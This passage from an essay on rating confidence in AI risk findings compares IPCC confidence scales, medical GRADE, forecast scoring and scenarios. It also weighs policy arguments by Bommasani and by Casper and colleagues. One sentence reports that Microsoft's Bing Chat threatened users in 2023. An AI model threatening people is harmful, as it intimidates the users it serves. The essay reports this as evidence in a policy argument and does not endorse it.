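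METR's 95% interval for the doubling time describes how well a line fits past models. It is not a prediction, so an author who used it to call the trend "very likely to continue" would be inventing a probability.

*Help for novices with biological weapons.* An author rating this claim at the end of December 2025 would have AISI's virus-protocol experiment, models' high scores on written questions about laboratory work, and developers' inconclusive safety tests. These results point in the same direction, but they mostly concern knowledge and written plans, while making a weapon also takes practical skill. That is limited evidence and at most medium agreement. The IPCC's grid has no explicit rule for this combination, but the IPCC lets authors report a low-confidence finding on a matter of major concern if they explain why.

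> AI models available in 2025 make it easier for novices to make biological weapons (limited evidence, medium agreement; low confidence; evidence up to December 2025). Traceable account: One experiment found a large effect on written protocols. Tests of written knowledge and developers' inconclusive results provide indirect support. The finding is included despite low confidence because the possible harm is very large.

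"Low confidence" here describes the evidence and doesn't mean the danger is improbable. An author could assign it whether their best guess at the probability was 5% or 50%. Anyone reusing this finding a year later would first have to look for newer trials, especially any in which novices did the laboratory work themselves.

### Where the scales fit badly

Evidence about AI is often less independent than it looks. Suppose $n$ papers use the same benchmark and the errors in their conclusions have a correlation of $\rho$. Together they are worth about as much as

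$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent papers. With a correlation of 0.5, ten papers are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth just under 2. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI benchmarks, but the formula shows why counting papers can badly mislead. Climate scientists can compare thermometers, satellites and ice cores, which go wrong in different ways. AI assessors should look for similar variety, such as a test by different makers, a trial with real users or a record of incidents, before calling evidence robust.

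Agreement is also harder to rate. Two experts can accept that a model scored 90% on GPQA Diamond while one thinks the score reflects scientific reasoning and the other thinks it mostly reflects recall. A single rating of "high agreement" would hide their dispute. Assessors could separately rate agreement about the score and about what it means. Otherwise, many benchmark papers could raise assessors' confidence while experts still disagree about what the tests measure, if assessors behave like the IPCC authors surveyed by Kause and colleagues.

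Confidence in a finding can also expire. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, list "temporal validity" among six properties that evidence about an AI system should have, because such systems keep changing. Their framework is for organisations that use AI, and they don't provide a way to calculate how long evidence stays valid. For time horizons, a rough calculation is possible. Suppose an assessment gives the longest horizon of any model, with an upper limit $u$ times the estimate. If horizons double every $d$ months, the true figure passes that limit after about

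$$t = d\,\log_2 u$$

months. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about 12 hours, with an upper limit of 66, so $u$ is 5.5. A finding with that range would last about 17 months if horizons doubled every seven months, but only nine if they doubled every 3.6 months. With an upper limit of 18 hours it would last four months or two, so a more precise finding would expire sooner. Assessors could print a "review by" date next to the confidence level, based on the faster rate.

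### GRADE, forecasts and scenarios

Medicine rates evidence with a different scheme, called GRADE. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) mentions it as an example of other fields' more mature ways of deciding which evidence is credible. GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or signs that researchers published only favourable results. They can also raise the rating of an observational study, for example when the effect is very large.

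GRADE would have helped with the 2026 Report's passage on programmers, where a randomised trial appeared merely as "one recent study" against many. It would also give the reason for low certainty about biological weapons, because writing a protocol is indirect evidence about making a weapon. In Srivastava and Sah's similar example of why study design matters, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced it at random and can compare the results with ordinary care, while the other let doctors use it wherever they found it helpful. The first hospital can much more confidently defend its decision to use the model.

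But GRADE suits questions about the effect of a treatment, and a benchmark score usually doesn't measure such an effect. Under GRADE, METR's trend would start at "low" because it is observational, even though METR measured it carefully. Assessors could use GRADE for studies of how AI affects people and the IPCC's scales for most other findings, as long as they don't use "low" in two senses in the same summary.

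Forecasts have an advantage over both schemes because people can check them later. The 2026 Report gives two median forecasts of the probability of a dramatic speed-up in AI progress, 20% from AI experts and 8% from generalist forecasters. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the speed-up happens, the experts score 0.64 and the generalists 0.85. If it doesn't, they score 0.04 and 0.006. Scores from several dozen events could show which group forecasts better, but a single score can't.

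AI assessors could check their own wording in the same way, and much sooner than climate scientists can, because many questions about AI are answered within a year or two. If they call 30 developments "likely", roughly 20 or more should happen. Confidence levels can't be scored this way because they don't correspond to probabilities.

Scenarios make much weaker claims. OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) describes four, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treats them all as plausible. Bengio and colleagues drew on this work for the 2026 Report. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, they name energy, high-quality data and chip production as possible limits on progress.

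A minister can use the four scenarios to test a plan, for instance by checking whether a law would still work if progress accelerated. The scenarios are less useful for deciding which outcome to prepare for first, and they become outdated. In the OECD's lowest scenario, progress plateaued at about the level of early 2026, but the longest time horizon has since grown from about 12 hours to about a working week. Progress could still stall before 2030, but on software tasks it would stall at a higher level than that scenario assumed.

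### Could a conference form the consensus?

Somebody has to find out what experts think before a report can rate their agreement. Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus. He considers the 2025 Report the best synthesis available but argues that nobody forms a consensus for AI policy. He wants NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, to do this. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, and he thinks no other AI conference has the same reach or reputation.

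Bommasani proposes cheap pilots: a working group that meets all year, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after. One topic he suggests is which evaluations represent the state of the art. The EU AI Act requires some developers to use such evaluations. A survey on this question would be especially useful to an assessment, which could then report a percentage and describe who answered instead of stating that "most experts agree."

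Bommasani expects critics to object that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people with opposite views of the future can still agree on how to measure something. His reply seems right for questions like whether a scoring script works, but less convincing for biological weapons, where assessors need virologists as well as machine-learning researchers. NeurIPS also depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, which Bommasani acknowledges but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage.

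Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN Panel existed, and the Panel now does part of the job he proposed. A NeurIPS working group could still help by rating a few dozen benchmarks each year for both international reports, but it should publish minority views. Bommasani notes a criticism that IPCC authors may neglect extreme outcomes because they find it easiest to agree on expected outcomes with numbers. AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks.

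### Is low confidence a reason to wait?

A minister could treat every finding without high confidence as a reason to do nothing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns against requiring such strong evidence before acting. It describes how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. This requirement can also keep the evidence from appearing, because companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.

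Casper and colleagues criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, in which Bommasani and 16 others argue for strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They also complain that five of the article's 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies. The two sides are closer than this criticism suggests, because Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing *substantive* regulation, which restricts what developers may do with their systems. They think limited understanding is a reason to adopt *process* regulation, such as registering models, reporting incidents and paying for outside risk assessments, because these rules produce evidence.

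The earlier model of a minister's decision supports them. Suppose again that the harm would be ten times the cost $C$ of preventing it, so the threshold for acting is 10%. The assessors have low confidence and consider probabilities of 2% and 30% equally plausible. The average is 16%, so the government should act even though the assessors are very unsure.

It would do better still to find out which figure is right, if it could do so before any harm occurred. If the answer is 2%, it can skip the measure and accept an expected loss of $0.02 \times 10C = 0.2C$. If the answer is 30%, it pays $C$ for the measure. The average cost is then

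$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2C) + \tfrac{1}{2}C = 0.6C,$$

compared with $C$ for acting straight away. The information is worth up to $0.4C$, so a reporting rule that cost less than this and settled the question in time would pay for itself.

The same reasoning limits what low confidence can justify. If the measure cost half as much as the harm it prevented, the threshold would be 50%, so even the higher estimate of 30% would not justify the measure. Casper and colleagues slightly understate the downsides of process rules when they call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. Outside assessments can be expensive, and a badly designed one could reassure people wrongly. Still, weak evidence generally supports cheap, reversible precautions much better than expensive, permanent ones.

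The effect of a low-confidence finding also depends on who has to supply the evidence. Srivastava and Sah would let an organisation use an AI system only if its confidence in that decision exceeded a threshold, which they set high where human safety is at stake. Low confidence would count against using a model under their rule, but the same evidence would leave the model on sale under a rule that required high confidence in the danger before any restriction. Choosing between these rules is a political decision, but assessors can word their findings so that they don't make it by accident. For biological weapons, they could write "low confidence, because there are few direct studies", and add that the same evidence doesn't show the models to be safe.
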